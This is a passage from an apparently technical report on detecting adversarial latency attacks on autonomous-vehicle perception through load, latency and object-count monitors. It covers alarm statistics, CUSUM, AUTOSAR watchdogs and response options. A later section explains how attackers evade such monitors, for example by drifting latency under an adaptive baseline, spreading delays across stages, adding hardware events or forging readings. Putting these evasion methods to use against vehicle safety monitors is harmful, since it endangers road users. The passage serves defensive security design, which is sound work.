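P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) · P(attack) / P(alarm).

The denominator covers alarms from both attacks and normal driving. Suppose a car experiences one attack per 10,000 hours, which is probably far too high for most cars today. The monitor catches 90% of attacks and raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours. The probability that an alarm is real is then

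0.9 × 0.0001 / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.083.

Over 10,000 hours of driving, the monitor produces about ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones. Even with this very good monitor, about eleven in twelve alarms are false. At 0.1 false alarms per hour, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise at most about one false alarm per 11,000 hours.

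An alarm raises the probability of an attack in that hour from 0.01% to 8%. That increase may justify saving the logs or comparing the camera with another sensor, but it would hardly justify an emergency stop on a motorway. The calculation also assumes that nobody triggers alarms on purpose.

### Ways to set the alarm level

A fixed limit is the simplest choice. The engineer picks a number, such as 100 ms, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as a frame takes longer. This suits a hard deadline, because a late result is a problem whatever caused it. It detects attacks poorly when normal latency varies a lot, because a limit high enough to avoid false alarms on a crowded road on a hot day could miss a large attack on an empty road.

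The limit can be set at a high percentile of measurements from clean driving. This adds no delay once the monitor is running, and the limit fits the particular computer and software. But the choice of percentile fixes the false-alarm rate in advance. A limit at the 99th percentile flags 1% of clean frames by definition, which is 360 false alarms per hour on the full-size vehicle's 10 Hz LiDAR pipeline.

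Estimating a much higher percentile takes far more data. A one-in-108-million frame appears about once every 1,000 hours on average, while the Autoware measurements on the vehicle lasted 50 minutes. Engineers can extrapolate from a shorter recording, but rare stalls often have different causes from ordinary slow frames, so the extrapolation may miss them. A percentile calculated from the last few minutes would adapt to heat and updates, but also to an attack that lasts long enough.

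**A conditional limit** depends on what the computer currently has to do. In the Apollo study, Liu and colleagues used a simple formula to predict how long one module would take to forecast the movements of nearby road users:

latency = Σ (time per object of type i × number of objects of type i) + offset.

They used the prediction to schedule tasks, but a monitor could compare it with the measured latency and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. The latency limit would then be higher in busy traffic than on an empty road. The monitor could also correct the prediction for clock speed. It has to wait for the object count, which usually delays the check by part of a frame's processing time, and it needs a separate deadline in case the count never arrives.

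The main weakness is that a latency attack works by increasing this same count. If a detector reports thousands of phantom objects, the formula predicts a long processing time and the monitor raises no alarm. The clock correction has a similar flaw, because an attack that heats the chip can lower the clock speed, and the correction then treats the resulting slowdown as normal.

One remedy is to treat an implausible number of objects as a warning. But Wang and colleagues point out that a fixed cap is hard to choose, because a low cap rejects real objects in a crowded scene and a high one lets phantom objects through. A count from another sensor would be harder to distort with a camera attack.

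The formula also needs data from unusual scenes. Apollo detected more than 50 obstacles in fewer than 900 of the frames that Pham and colleagues replayed (less than 0.3%). Many of these frames probably came from the same few places, so they are weak evidence about crowded roads in general. A straight-line formula would also underestimate the NMS time when there are many boxes.

**A running test** adds up small deviations over many frames. The best-known version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

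S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − k).

Here x_t is the latency of the current frame, m is the normal latency and k is a small allowance. The total S_t grows while frames are slower than m + k and shrinks when they are faster, but it never falls below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t reaches a limit h.

For example, suppose every clean frame takes exactly 20 ms, and the engineer chooses k = 2 ms and h = 20 ms. An attack that adds 4 ms to each frame increases the total by 2 ms per frame and triggers an alarm after ten frames.

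| Change | Extra time | Frames until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Strong latency attack | 68.5 ms per frame | 1 |
| Weak latency attack | 4 ms per frame | 10 |
| Very weak latency attack | 1.5 ms per frame | Never |
| GPU clock falls from 1,020 to 816 MHz | 5 ms per frame | 7 |
| One stall caused by another program | 98 ms once | 1 |

CUSUM can detect a weak attack that a limit of, say, 30 ms per frame would miss, but the last two rows are false alarms. Counting at most 8 ms per frame prevents the false alarm from the stall. The strong attack then takes three frames to detect, which is still only a tenth of a second. But the clock change triggers an alarm after seven frames as before, because it looks just like a sustained weak attack.

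CUSUM therefore works best on the difference between the measured latency and a conditional prediction, because it then accumulates only the latency that the scene and clock speed do not explain. If the prediction is slightly too low for a whole stretch of road, though, CUSUM accumulates that error too. The usual formulas for choosing the threshold h assume independent errors, so an engineer should set h using long recordings of real driving.

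### Why balanced test sets say little about the road

Researchers often test a detector on equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs. Suppose it catches 90% of the adversarial ones and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Its accuracy is 94.5%, and almost 99% of its alarms are correct.

Suppose that on the road an attack lasts 10 seconds and occurs once per 10,000 hours. Over that period, the same detector flags 270 of the 300 attacked frames and about 10.8 million clean ones, so only about one flagged frame in 40,000 comes from an attack.

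The clean half of a test set is also too small to measure a very low false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent clean inputs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In their Jetson experiment, Bouhlal and Brust tested each classifier on about 3,000 clean images. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on those images, its true rate could have been 0.1%, or 108 false alarms per hour. Showing that a monitor raises at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm.

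Tests on moving vehicles can have the same problem. In the robot-car experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the ten trials of each attack contain only 50 seconds of normal driving in total. Short trials are a sensible way to measure how an attack changes the load, but 50 seconds on one indoor track doesn't cover the variation caused by heavy traffic, hot weather or software updates.

A better evaluation would test detection and false alarms separately. Short attack trials can measure how often and how quickly the monitor detects an attack. For false alarms, the developers would need long recordings of ordinary driving, including start-up and hot weather, and would have to report alarms per hour instead of accuracy. They should also set the alarm threshold using data from some vehicles and days, and count false alarms on others.

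## Designing and installing a monitor in a vehicle

Carmakers could build much of a load monitor from parts already in vehicle software, such as timers that check whether a program finishes in time. The most useful addition is a count of boxes and tracks, because the software can read and limit both counts before the slow stages begin. The vehicle should respond safely to a late result whatever its cause, but a late result alone is not enough evidence for the monitor to report an attack.

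### Where to place the probes

Timing should start when the camera captures the frame, not when the frame enters the network. In the 2020 experiment, the malware altered each image before the driving model received it, so a timer at the network's input could have missed the 42 ms that IT-FGSM added on the Epoch model. Timestamps after each stage show where a delay occurs.

Nguyen and colleagues logged timestamps at every stage of their robot car's pipeline and set limits of 33 ms for the network and 100 ms from image capture to motor command. In two of their attacks, software delayed or dropped camera frames before they reached the network. The frame rate fell by about 75%, but memory use did not rise. Timestamps reveal such an attack immediately, whereas GPU readings would show at most a drop in utilisation.

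In the TrackFlood tests, Gu and colleagues timed the detector with event markers on the GPU and the tracker with the CPU's clock, then added the two times. They made the CPU wait for the GPU before reading the markers. A vehicle program can avoid extra waiting by reading the markers when the CPU needs the detections anyway.

| Probe | Cost | Attacks it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp after each stage | Usually far below a millisecond | Attack programs and phantom objects | Heat and other programs also cause delays |
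| GPU event markers | Two markers per stage | Phantom objects that slow NMS on the GPU | No information about CPU work |
| Memory per program | A query about once a second | Attack programs that run separately | Tegrastats gives only the total on a Jetson |
| GPU utilisation | One reading for the whole device | Attack programs that run for seconds | Can fall during a latency attack |
| Number of boxes and tracks | A few numbers per frame | Phantom objects | Needs access to the perception software |

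None of these probes is suited to detecting a ready-made image that changes only the values in a fixed calculation. Such images produced no usable signal in the Jetson experiment, so a vehicle needs a detector that examines the image itself.

Counting takes little processing time. In the tracker defence *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), counting, limiting and deleting tracks took roughly 1 ms per frame. This made the tracker about a third slower on clean video but added only about 2% to the whole pipeline's processing time.

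### Counting boxes before they cause a delay

The number of boxes is known before they cause a delay, whereas latency can be measured only afterwards. Overload, for example, causes most of its delay during NMS, so the software can count the candidates as soon as the network finishes and limit them in the same frame.

A count of tracks or detections does not depend directly on clock speed, temperature or competing programs. Gu and colleagues left timing out of TrackShield because a latency trigger would need new settings for each device and would react to heat. They monitor the number of tracks, its growth, the number of detections that could start new tracks, and the number of tracks multiplied by the number of detections.

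The share of tracks and detections that have a match also helps to distinguish an attack from a crowd, because real people match their tracks from frame to frame more often than phantoms do. The median share fell from 70% on clean video to 52% under attack for tracks, and from 55% to 25% for detections. These medians are far enough apart to be useful, but a single frame could still be misclassified.

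A test for TrackFlood suggests that the object count responds to the attack rather than to image noise in general. The detector found 7.5 objects per clean frame, 7.3 and 7.7 with two kinds of random noise, and 10.5 with an adversarial perturbation of the same strength. The test used only six frames, but it included a random-noise control, which the workstation GPU experiment lacked.

If the software limits the number of objects entering every stage whose workload depends on that number, phantom objects can no longer cause a long delay, so the vehicle does not need to monitor latency or utilisation to detect this kind of attack. It still needs a deadline timer, because heat or an attack program can delay a frame that contains a normal number of objects.

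The limit has to cover every stage that processes detections. Gu and colleagues also tested TrackShield on a tracker that runs a second network to compare the appearance of objects. Under attack, tracking took 26.65 seconds per frame without TrackShield and still took 10.94 seconds with it. The appearance network took about 10.85 of those 10.94 seconds because it processed the detections before the limit applied.

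### Limits before and after a stage

In their survey, Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on what enters a stage from limits on what leaves it. Ultralytics' YOLO software has both. Its max_det setting limits the number of boxes after NMS to 300 by default. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered it to 10, which cut the output under four attacks from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. This protects the tracker but doesn't reduce the computation in NMS, because the code calculates the complete list before shortening it.

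The max_nms setting limits how many boxes enter NMS, so it can limit the time NMS takes. Its default of 30,000 is above YOLOv5s's maximum of 25,200 boxes, so the default has no effect if each box enters once. An engineer would have to choose a much lower number. According to the survey, nobody has measured how this kind of limit changes NMS time under attack.

Ultralytics also has a time limit, after which it skips the remaining images in a batch, but a vehicle that processes one image at a time has none left to skip.

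For TrackFlood, Gu and colleagues measured how many normal detections a low limit removes. They limited how many of RT-DETR's detections reached the tracker, and timed the pipeline under their weaker attack:

| Maximum detections | Clean detections kept | Total time under attack, relative to clean |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 1.08 |
| 40 | 97% | 1.07 |
| 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| 10 | 42% | 1.01 |

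Discarding more than half of the normal detections to avoid an 8% slowdown would be a bad choice for a car. A better limit would still prevent a missed deadline, but ordinary traffic would almost never reach it.

TrackShield sets tighter limits, at the 99th percentile of the counts on clean video. On 11% of clean frames, at least one limit took effect. This hardly affected the tracking score, but the clean frames used to set the limits came from the same video as the test frames. On a busier street, the same limits would probably remove more real objects.

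### Watchdogs in vehicle software

Many vehicle computers already run software that checks the timing of other programs. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, publishes common specifications for it. In AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2023), a program reports when it reaches certain points in its code, called checkpoints. The watchdog software can then make three checks:

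- Alive supervision checks how often the program reaches a checkpoint in a given period.
- Deadline supervision checks that the time between two checkpoints is neither too long nor too short, and that the second checkpoint arrives at all.
- Logical supervision checks the order of the checkpoints.

Deadline supervision is very close to the latency monitor a vehicle needs. An engineer could place one checkpoint at image capture and another after the tracker. The minimum time could in principle also reveal frames that finish too early because an attack has hidden most of the objects, although frames of an empty road would finish about as early.

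AUTOSAR's *Specification of Platform Health Management* (2025) covers the AUTOSAR platform for more powerful computers. When a program keeps failing its checks, the health software notifies a component called State Management, which can switch a group of programs to another state. If State Management does not respond in time, the health software triggers the hardware watchdog. The watchdog usually resets the whole computer, so AUTOSAR treats triggering it as a last resort. In a moving car, a reset could leave the planner without camera results until the computer restarts.

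The specification has two gaps for detecting attacks. A program's limits cannot change while it is running, so deadline supervision cannot allow more time in heavy traffic. The specification also lists only one security event for the health software, which is an application being denied access to it. A missed deadline leads to health messages and a recovery action, but a manufacturer would have to add a link to the security system.

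According to AUTOSAR, the functional safety standard ISO 26262 requires health monitoring, including checks of timing and program sequence. It also requires a reaction to any safety-relevant failure. The standard covers malfunctions, so it supports responding to late results but doesn't provide a method for recognising an attacker.

Similar open-source tools exist. Eclipse S-CORE's *Health Monitor* offers the same three checks, and a separate launch manager checks that the monitor itself is running. The driving systems Autoware and Apollo also include modules that monitor the computer and its programs.

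### What the rules say about detecting attacks

*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) contains the rules for approving vehicles for cyber security. Paragraph 5.1.1(d), which the Secure Controls Framework reproduces, refers to measures to detect and respond to possible attacks.

Paragraph 7.3.7 is more specific. As GlobalAutoRegs' *Cybersecurity* page quotes it, the manufacturer has to take measures for each vehicle type that:

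- detect and prevent cyber-attacks on the vehicles;
- help the manufacturer to monitor threats, vulnerabilities and attacks;
- provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks.

The paragraph does not mention GPU load, latency or any other reading. However, the regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, organisation or person. An image designed to slow a detector seems to fit that definition. A load monitor could contribute to all three measures, but installing one would not by itself prove that a vehicle meets them.

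ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, mainly covers the manufacturer's processes, such as collecting and assessing information about security events and responding to incidents. It leaves the choice of onboard detector to the manufacturer.

### Late results and suspected attacks

A monitor should report late results and suspected attacks separately. The car has to respond to a late result within a fraction of a second, when the cause hardly matters, but the monitor can wait for more evidence before reporting an attack.

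| Observation | Ordinary explanation | Evidence that would suggest an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Far more boxes than usual and slow NMS | A crowd | Few objects on LiDAR or radar, and few matches with existing tracks |
| Long delay between image capture and the network | A busy computer or a camera fault | An unknown program, or an image that changed on the way |
| All GPU stages slower by the same factor | A lower clock speed | None from timing alone |
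| Missing frames and a less busy GPU | A loose cable or a full queue | Unexpected network traffic |

A vehicle could check whether an image was changed between the camera and the perception software without measuring latency or GPU use. The camera software could attach a cryptographic signature to each frame, and the perception software could verify it just before resizing the image. This would detect malware adding a universal perturbation, an attack that the GPU readings almost entirely missed in 2020. It would fail if the malware controlled the program that signs or verifies the frames, and it cannot detect a sticker on a sign.

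TrackShield shows why the two reports need different standards of evidence. At its default setting, the monitor intervened on 5.2% of clean frames, or about 1.6 times per second at 30 frames per second. That rate is tolerable for a defence that hardly affects normal tracking, but it would make the monitor useless for reporting attacks.

### Responses and their risks

The responses below are ordered from mildest to most drastic. The first two can run all the time, and the others should depend on how old or unreliable the perception results have become.

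| Response | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Any unusual reading | Lost evidence or full storage |
| Limit boxes and tracks | Always | Removing real objects in a crowd |
| Drop the frame and reuse the last result | One late frame | Missing an object that has just appeared |
| Switch to a simpler detector or another sensor | Repeated late or implausible results | Lower accuracy, or the same attack working again |
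| Slow down | Perception stays impaired | A collision from behind |
| Stop | No reliable perception remains | Stopping in a live traffic lane |

Lossy compression can remove evidence of an attack from a log. In tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, three of four latency attacks on one YOLO model no longer produced extra boxes after the images were saved as JPEGs. The log should therefore keep some frames without lossy compression. Ten seconds of uncompressed 640 × 640 pixel colour images at 30 frames per second take up about 370 MB, so the car would have to save them only around selected events.

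The software can reuse a result for a short time because the tracker can predict where known objects will move. At 15 m/s, the car travels 0.5 metres for each skipped frame. The prediction does not include a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road, so the software should allow only a few skipped frames in a row.

A defence that limits the load may still leave the car unable to perceive the road. In an accuracy test on attacked video, Gu and colleagues found that the tracker with TrackShield missed 12,047 of 12,075 real object positions. Without the defence, it missed 8,263 and reported 189,508 false positions. The test did not limit how visible the attack's changes could be, so a subtler attack might do less damage. But when camera tracking is this poor, the car should treat it as failed and use another sensor, even if every result arrives on time.

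Deleting tracks is also riskier than leaving them out of one calculation. While TrackShield's strongest response is active, it deletes every new track, including those of real objects. In one crowded video, the attack raised the average number of tracks only from 42 to 50, but the defence cut it to 4. In a separate accuracy test, the tracking score collapsed at the most sensitive alarm setting unless the defence spared tracks in their first frame and relaxed another condition.

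Slowing down gives late results more time to arrive. In the earlier example, an obstacle comes into view 40 metres ahead and the car brakes at 6 m/s². At 15 m/s, the car has 1.4 seconds before it must brake. At 10 m/s, it needs only 8.3 metres to stop, so it has about 3.2 seconds. This moderate reduction in speed more than doubles the time available, with less risk of being hit from behind than in an emergency stop.

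### Running the monitor on a separate processor

A monitor on the perception computer can freeze along with the programs it checks. According to documentation from CentOS, a Linux distribution, an external watchdog can respond even when the main system does not. In a vehicle, the watchdog could be a small safety processor with its own clock and power supply.

After each frame, the perception computer would send the safety processor the frame number, capture time, stage times, object counts and GPU clock speed. At 32 bytes per message, this comes to less than 1 kilobyte per second. The safety processor would detect a missing message without waiting for a slow frame to end, and an overloaded GPU could not delay the processor's calculations.

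The safety processor's clock must be regularly synchronised with the perception computer's so that it can calculate how old a result is. If the two clocks differ by 50 parts per million, they drift apart by 180 ms in an hour, which is more than the time allowed from camera to motor on the robot car. The safety processor also needs a way to slow the car or activate a backup system. If it can only reset the perception computer, the car may get no result instead of a late one.

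The arrival time is the only information in these messages that the safety processor measures itself. The box counts and stage times come from the perception computer, so they are no more trustworthy than the software that sends them.

### A design for a 30-frame-per-second detector

The following design uses YOLOv5s on a Jetson Orin NX and runs its stages one after another. Underload measured the 19.2 ms for a clean image and the 68.5 ms that Overload adds. The other times are rough assumptions.

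The software passes at most 3,000 candidate boxes to NMS, about 30 times the 101 boxes in the clean frame from the Groundswell attack. If 20,000 boxes add 68.5 ms and the added time grows with the square of the number of boxes, 3,000 boxes add about 1.5 ms.

| Stage | Normal frame | 3,000 candidates | 3,000 candidates, GPU clock 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and resizing | 2.0 ms | 2.0 ms | 2.0 ms |
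| Detector with normal NMS | 19.2 ms | 19.2 ms | 24.0 ms |
| Additional NMS work | 0 ms | 1.5 ms | 1.9 ms |
| Tracker | 4.0 ms | 4.0 ms | 4.0 ms |
| Monitor | 1.0 ms | 1.0 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Total | 26.2 ms | 27.7 ms | 32.9 ms |

At the lower clock speed, the computer still finishes 0.4 ms before the 33.3 ms deadline. With a limit of 5,000 candidates, it would take about 36 ms in total and miss the deadline.

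The tracker could easily use up that 0.4 ms. Even with all of TrackShield's limits active, tracking took about 2 ms longer under attack than on clean video. A hot computer would then miss the deadline. The engineer could use a smaller network or switch to 20 frames per second before the clock speed falls that far.

At the normal clock speed, there is more room. In their survey, Gu and colleagues give a condition for when a slowdown in one stage causes a missed deadline:

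A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

A is the factor by which the stage slows down, D is the deadline, T is the normal total time and f is the stage's share of that time. Here D is 33.3 ms, T is 26.2 ms and f for the tracker is 4.0/26.2. The tracker can take about 2.8 times as long, 11 ms instead of 4 ms, before the frame is late.

The deadline timer should measure the age of the newest result, counted from image capture. In normal operation, a result is 26 ms old when it arrives and almost 60 ms old when the next one replaces it, so a limit of 50 ms would trigger on every frame. If one result is missing, the age reaches 93 ms before the next one arrives. A limit of 100 ms therefore allows one missing result and triggers a response when two in a row are missing. At 15 m/s, the car has then moved 1.5 metres since the camera captured the newest usable frame.

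To report attacks, the monitor could log every frame with more than 1,000 candidates. If the limit of 3,000 takes effect on at least three of five successive frames, the software would compare the objects detected by the camera with those detected by LiDAR or radar, and report a suspected attack only if they clearly disagree. These numbers are only starting points.

Before installation, the engineer should use artificial boxes and tracks to reach every limit while the board is hot and all other programs are running. This tests the longest delay directly, without requiring an example of every attack.

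### Detectors that examine the image

An image-based detector can catch attacks that leave the load unchanged, as the image-feature classifiers did in Bouhlal and Brust's experiment. Two detectors from 2026 are closer to what a vehicle would need.

*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and compares current images with previous ones. A small network turns each image into 64 numbers, and two more networks check for inconsistencies between cameras and over time. The detector distinguishes clean images from three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, electromagnetic interference, and ghost objects that produce many false detections. It doesn't need access to the driving system's internals.

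The ghost-object attack is the most relevant to load monitoring, because ghost objects can also slow down a tracker. A high object count alone is not evidence of an attack, but the image detector could provide that evidence. However, the detector is trained on examples of the three attacks, so it may not detect a different one.

*Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows* (Gasimov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, trains a detector only on clean traffic-sign images. The detector estimates how probable a new image's pixels are and flags the image if they are improbable. Adding internal values from the traffic-sign network made detection worse and too slow for real-time use. Gasimov attributes the worse detection to successful attacks producing internal values that resemble those of a real sign. The pixel-only version was light enough to be practical, but the tests covered only digital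 attacks, not physical patches.

Latency limits how an engineer can combine these detectors with the design above. A normal frame leaves 7.1 ms unused, but a frame with a full candidate list on a hot computer leaves only 0.4 ms. An image detector that shares the GPU could cause the missed deadlines that the load monitor is supposed to catch. Sahu and colleagues describe their detector as low-latency, but their driving simulator waited for the driving system at each 50 ms step, so a delay did not make the simulated car react late.

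The image detector could run on a separate accelerator, or check only every third frame. At 30 frames per second, that gives ten checks per second, and a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres between checks. The detector should receive the same image as the perception network, because an image taken directly from the camera would not contain changes that malware makes later.

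## How an attacker could avoid or misuse the monitor

An attacker who knows about a load monitor can easily avoid it when trying to cause a wrong output, because that requires no extra computation. A latency attack is harder to hide because the monitor measures the same delay that endangers the car. An attacker could also misuse the monitor by triggering a false alarm, which can slow or stop the car.

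### Attacks that add no load

A universal perturbation barely changes the monitor's readings, and a printed patch adds no operations to a network with fixed layers. Lowering the alarm limit to catch these attacks would mostly flag more clean frames.

The black-box tests by Deng and colleagues reveal a further weakness. IT-FGSM and Opt need access to the driving model while the car is moving, so an attacker without that access can use only the other three attacks, which the monitor detects poorly or not at all. The monitor therefore works best against an attacker who has full access to the model but uses it inefficiently.

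A second detector that examines the image, such as feature squeezing, could make these attacks harder. Deng and colleagues mention a method that evades feature squeezing, but they left it out because it takes 20 to 30 seconds for one image of a handwritten digit, which is too slow for a moving car. A load monitor would also very easily detect malware that ran this method on board. Each detector could therefore catch attacks that evade the other, as long as the attacker has to compute on the vehicle. An attacker might instead spend days preparing one universal perturbation that evades both, so a defender should first test the two detectors together against such a perturbation.

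### Delays below the alarm level

If the alarm limit for a stage is its deadline, a latency attack that stays below the limit to avoid the alarm cannot make that stage late. The harm from a misprediction attack does not depend on load in this way, as the universal perturbations in the 2020 experiment showed.

Even a latency attack can avoid detection by spreading small delays across stages. A normal frame takes 26.2 ms in the 30-frame-per-second design described earlier. If the engineer sets a separate limit for each stage at 30% above its normal time, an attack that slows every stage by just under 30% brings the total to about 34 ms, which misses the 33.3 ms deadline without triggering any alarm. To prevent this, the stage limits have to add up to no more than 33.3 ms, which allows each stage about 27% above its normal time. Using one timer for the whole path from image capture is simpler.

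Delays can also add up from frame to frame. If a new frame arrives every 33.3 ms and each takes 34 ms to process, a pipeline that queues its frames falls behind by about 0.7 ms per frame. After one minute its results are 1.2 seconds late, but a monitor with a limit of 35 ms per frame would never raise an alarm. Measuring the age of each result would reveal this delay, and dropping old frames would keep it from building up.

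The argument also fails if the limit is well above the deadline. For example, if the limit were the 99th percentile of the full-size Autoware vehicle's latency, an attack could delay a typical result by about half a second without triggering an alarm. The deadline should therefore be based on the car's speed and braking distance, not on the spread of latencies in clean driving.

### More energy at similar speed

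An attacker might also want to waste energy without causing a noticeable delay. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, tested this on spiking neural networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses (spikes) instead of continuous numbers. On chips built for these networks, a silent neuron causes almost no work. The number of operations is

Σ (spikes from neuron n × connections leaving neuron n),

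so an input that produces more spikes uses more energy. The researchers either optimised an alteration for each input or applied one fixed alteration to all inputs:

| Network | Operations, individual alteration | Same answer | Operations, fixed alteration | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.50 × clean | 99.5% | 1.19 × clean | 91% |
| Spoken digits | 1.61 × clean | 99.9% | 1.24 × clean | 73% |
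| Hand gestures | 2.60 × clean | 98.5% | 1.09 × clean | 89% |

Each individual alteration took up to four minutes to compute on a data-centre GPU, so only the fixed alteration suits a live stream of inputs.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos wanted the decision time to stay about the same, but they did not include it in their optimisation. They measured it afterwards as the point in the recording when the network's running answer first matches its final answer. Individual alterations delayed the decision by at most about 6 ms on average, and for two networks they made it earlier. The fixed alteration delayed the decision on handwritten digits by about 42 ms, which is longer than a camera frame. These times are positions in the recording, so they don't show how long a chip would take to process it.

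The energy figures are estimates too. The researchers multiplied the number of operations by a published energy per operation for Intel's Loihi chip and left out the energy the chip uses regardless of spikes. For the gesture network, the fixed alteration would add about 70 joules per day at one recognition per second, which a 50-watt vehicle computer uses in 1.4 seconds.

Little of this carries over to GPUs. Raptis and Stratigopoulos point out that the operation count of a dense network hardly depends on the input. They also note that Phantom Sponges first tried to slow YOLO's network itself and turned to NMS when that failed. The closest vehicle example is TrackFlood's weaker attack, which slowed ByteTrack without causing a missed deadline, but it limited the pixel changes, not the added time.

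### A baseline that follows the attack

Some monitors update their idea of normal latency while the car drives, to allow for heat and software changes. An attacker could try to raise the latency slowly enough for this baseline to follow. A common update rule is

m_t = m_{t−1} + a(x_t − m_{t−1}),

where x_t is the latest latency, m_t is the baseline and a is the learning rate. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when a frame is more than k above the previous baseline. If the latency rises by r per frame, the gap settles at r/a, so the attack avoids the alarm as long as r is less than a × k.

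With a = 0.001 and k = 4 ms, the latency can rise by almost 0.004 ms per frame, or 7.2 ms per minute. It would go from 20 ms to the 33.3 ms deadline in just under two minutes.

A learning rate 100 times lower would extend this to about three hours, but it would also make the alarm last longer after ordinary changes. If a lower clock speed suddenly added 5 ms to every frame, the alarm would stay on for about 12 minutes instead of 7 seconds.

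It is better to keep a limit fixed at the deadline, even when the baseline changes. A gradual attack could then use up the spare time before the deadline, but making results late would trigger an alarm. The car could also process a standard set of images whenever it is parked and compare the time taken with a factory value. Because the images are always the same, a longer time would indicate a slower computer rather than a more demanding scene.

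An attacker would struggle to sustain such an attack for minutes with a sticker, because a moving car passes it in seconds. Malware, or a projector on a nearby car, would be more plausible.

### The dispute over malware detection

Security researchers have a longer record of using processor counters to detect malware. In 2013, Demme, Maycock and colleagues reported nearly 90% accuracy with 3% false positives for some mobile malware in *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters*. They argued that an attacker can rewrite a malicious program's code but can't change the tasks it has to perform, so its pattern of counts should stay similar.

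In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) disputed this approach. They ran 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs 32 times each. Several earlier studies had put runs of the same program into both the training and the test data, a flaw similar to the shuffling of lines in Zoppi and Ceccarelli's GPU experiment.

In one comparison, testing only on unseen programs reduced a neural network's F1-score from 79% to 36%. (The F1-score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) But when Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison 1,000 times, the average was about 74% with either way of splitting the data, though the results varied more when the test programs were new. On this data, the flawed split therefore mattered less on average than in the single comparison.

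The criticism about false alarms is more convincing. Zhou and colleagues report that over 20% of alarms were false, even though half of the programs were malicious. They calculate that such a detector would wrongly flag 264 of the 1,323 programs in a Windows 7 installation. This calculation confuses the share of alarms that are false with the share of harmless programs that trigger an alarm. Their results for a decision tree on unseen programs imply that about 16% of harmless programs trigger an alarm, so the detector would wrongly flag roughly 207 programs, which would still make it unusable.

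They also put ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files to extort money, inside the text editor Notepad++. None of their classifiers detected it, even after training on Notepad++ and the ransomware separately. Encryption produces similar counts whether the user or a criminal holds the key. A load monitor has a similar problem telling a real crowd from a crowd of phantom objects.

In *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (2019), Das, Werner and colleagues examined 41 security papers and found that only 4 acknowledged that counter readings vary between identical runs. They also found that reading the counters more often can make detection worse. One exploit detector caught 19% of its targets when it read the counters at every sixth relevant event, and none when it read them at every event, partly because each reading added to the counts.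 They concluded that counters are too fragile to be the only evidence for the kinds of detection they studied.

This research continued after the critiques. In *A Cautionary Tale*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) wrote that many later researchers had avoided the flaws they described. In *Silent Blindness*, Zeraatkar, Kamran and colleagues (2026) cite a 2022 paper about putting such detectors into practice.

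### Adding events to fool a classifier

Other researchers tested whether malware can deliberately change its counts. Dinakarrao, Amberkar and colleagues described such an attack in *Adversarial Attack on Microarchitectural Events based Malware Detectors*. Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020) replicated an attack of this kind on a Raspberry Pi in *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*. A harmless-looking program ran alongside the malware and added events such as wrongly predicted branches. The share of correct alarms fell from 76% to 54% for a decision tree and from 72% to 51% for a neural network.

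As a defence, Kuruvila and colleagues switched at random between classifiers that used different counters, which restored the figures to 72% and 73%. They estimated the chance of guessing the exact combination of classifiers and counters at about 1 in 10^1864. This probability is a poor measure of security, because an attacker only has to fool most of the classifiers in use, and the tested defence had two.

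Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021), in *Stochastic-HMDs*, tested an attacker who queried a malware detector to train a copy of it. The copy agreed with the original in more than 99% of cases. After the attacker used the copy to modify the malware, the original detector's detection rate fell from about 92% to 24%. This detector used records of executed instructions because the researchers considered performance counters unreliable. They proposed running the detector at a voltage low enough to cause occasional calculation errors, which makes its decisions harder to copy.

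These attacks only add events, which is enough to fool a trained classifier that may treat more events of one kind as a sign of a harmless program. Extra work does not help an attacker avoid a simple latency limit, because it makes an alarm more likely. A manufacturer that feeds a dozen GPU readings into a trained classifier loses this protection. An alarm for unusually low GPU utilisation is also weaker than a latency limit, since malware could hide the drop by giving the GPU unnecessary work.

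Keeping the alarm limit secret offers little protection. If a car visibly slows down at each alarm, someone with the same model can find a limit between 0 and 100 ms to within 1 ms in about seven trials by halving the range each time. Varying the limit at random doesn't help much, because the attacker can stay below its lowest value. The monitor should therefore be designed to protect the car even when the attacker knows every setting.

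### False readings and damaged monitors

Malware with administrator rights can replace the readings with old or invented values. Malware without those rights may still be able to distort a count. Das and colleagues showed that certain memory accesses make a processor count too many instructions, and that about 20 extra would let an exploit evade one published defence.

Demme and colleagues proposed running the malware detector in secure hardware beneath the operating system. In a vehicle, a separate safety processor could time the results itself. Malware could still send that processor an old result labelled as new, so the camera's signature should cover the frame number and capture time, and each result should include that signature. The safety processor could also compare the reported GPU load with a power sensor that the perception computer does not control. These checks would not catch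 malware that sends a wrong steering command on time with a valid signature.

The monitor itself can also fail, by accident or because someone tampers with the chip. Zeraatkar and colleagues simulated 453,174 faults in malware detectors based on performance counters. Each fault fixed one decision at a constant value or flipped one bit of a stored number. The table gives average shares for two types of detector:

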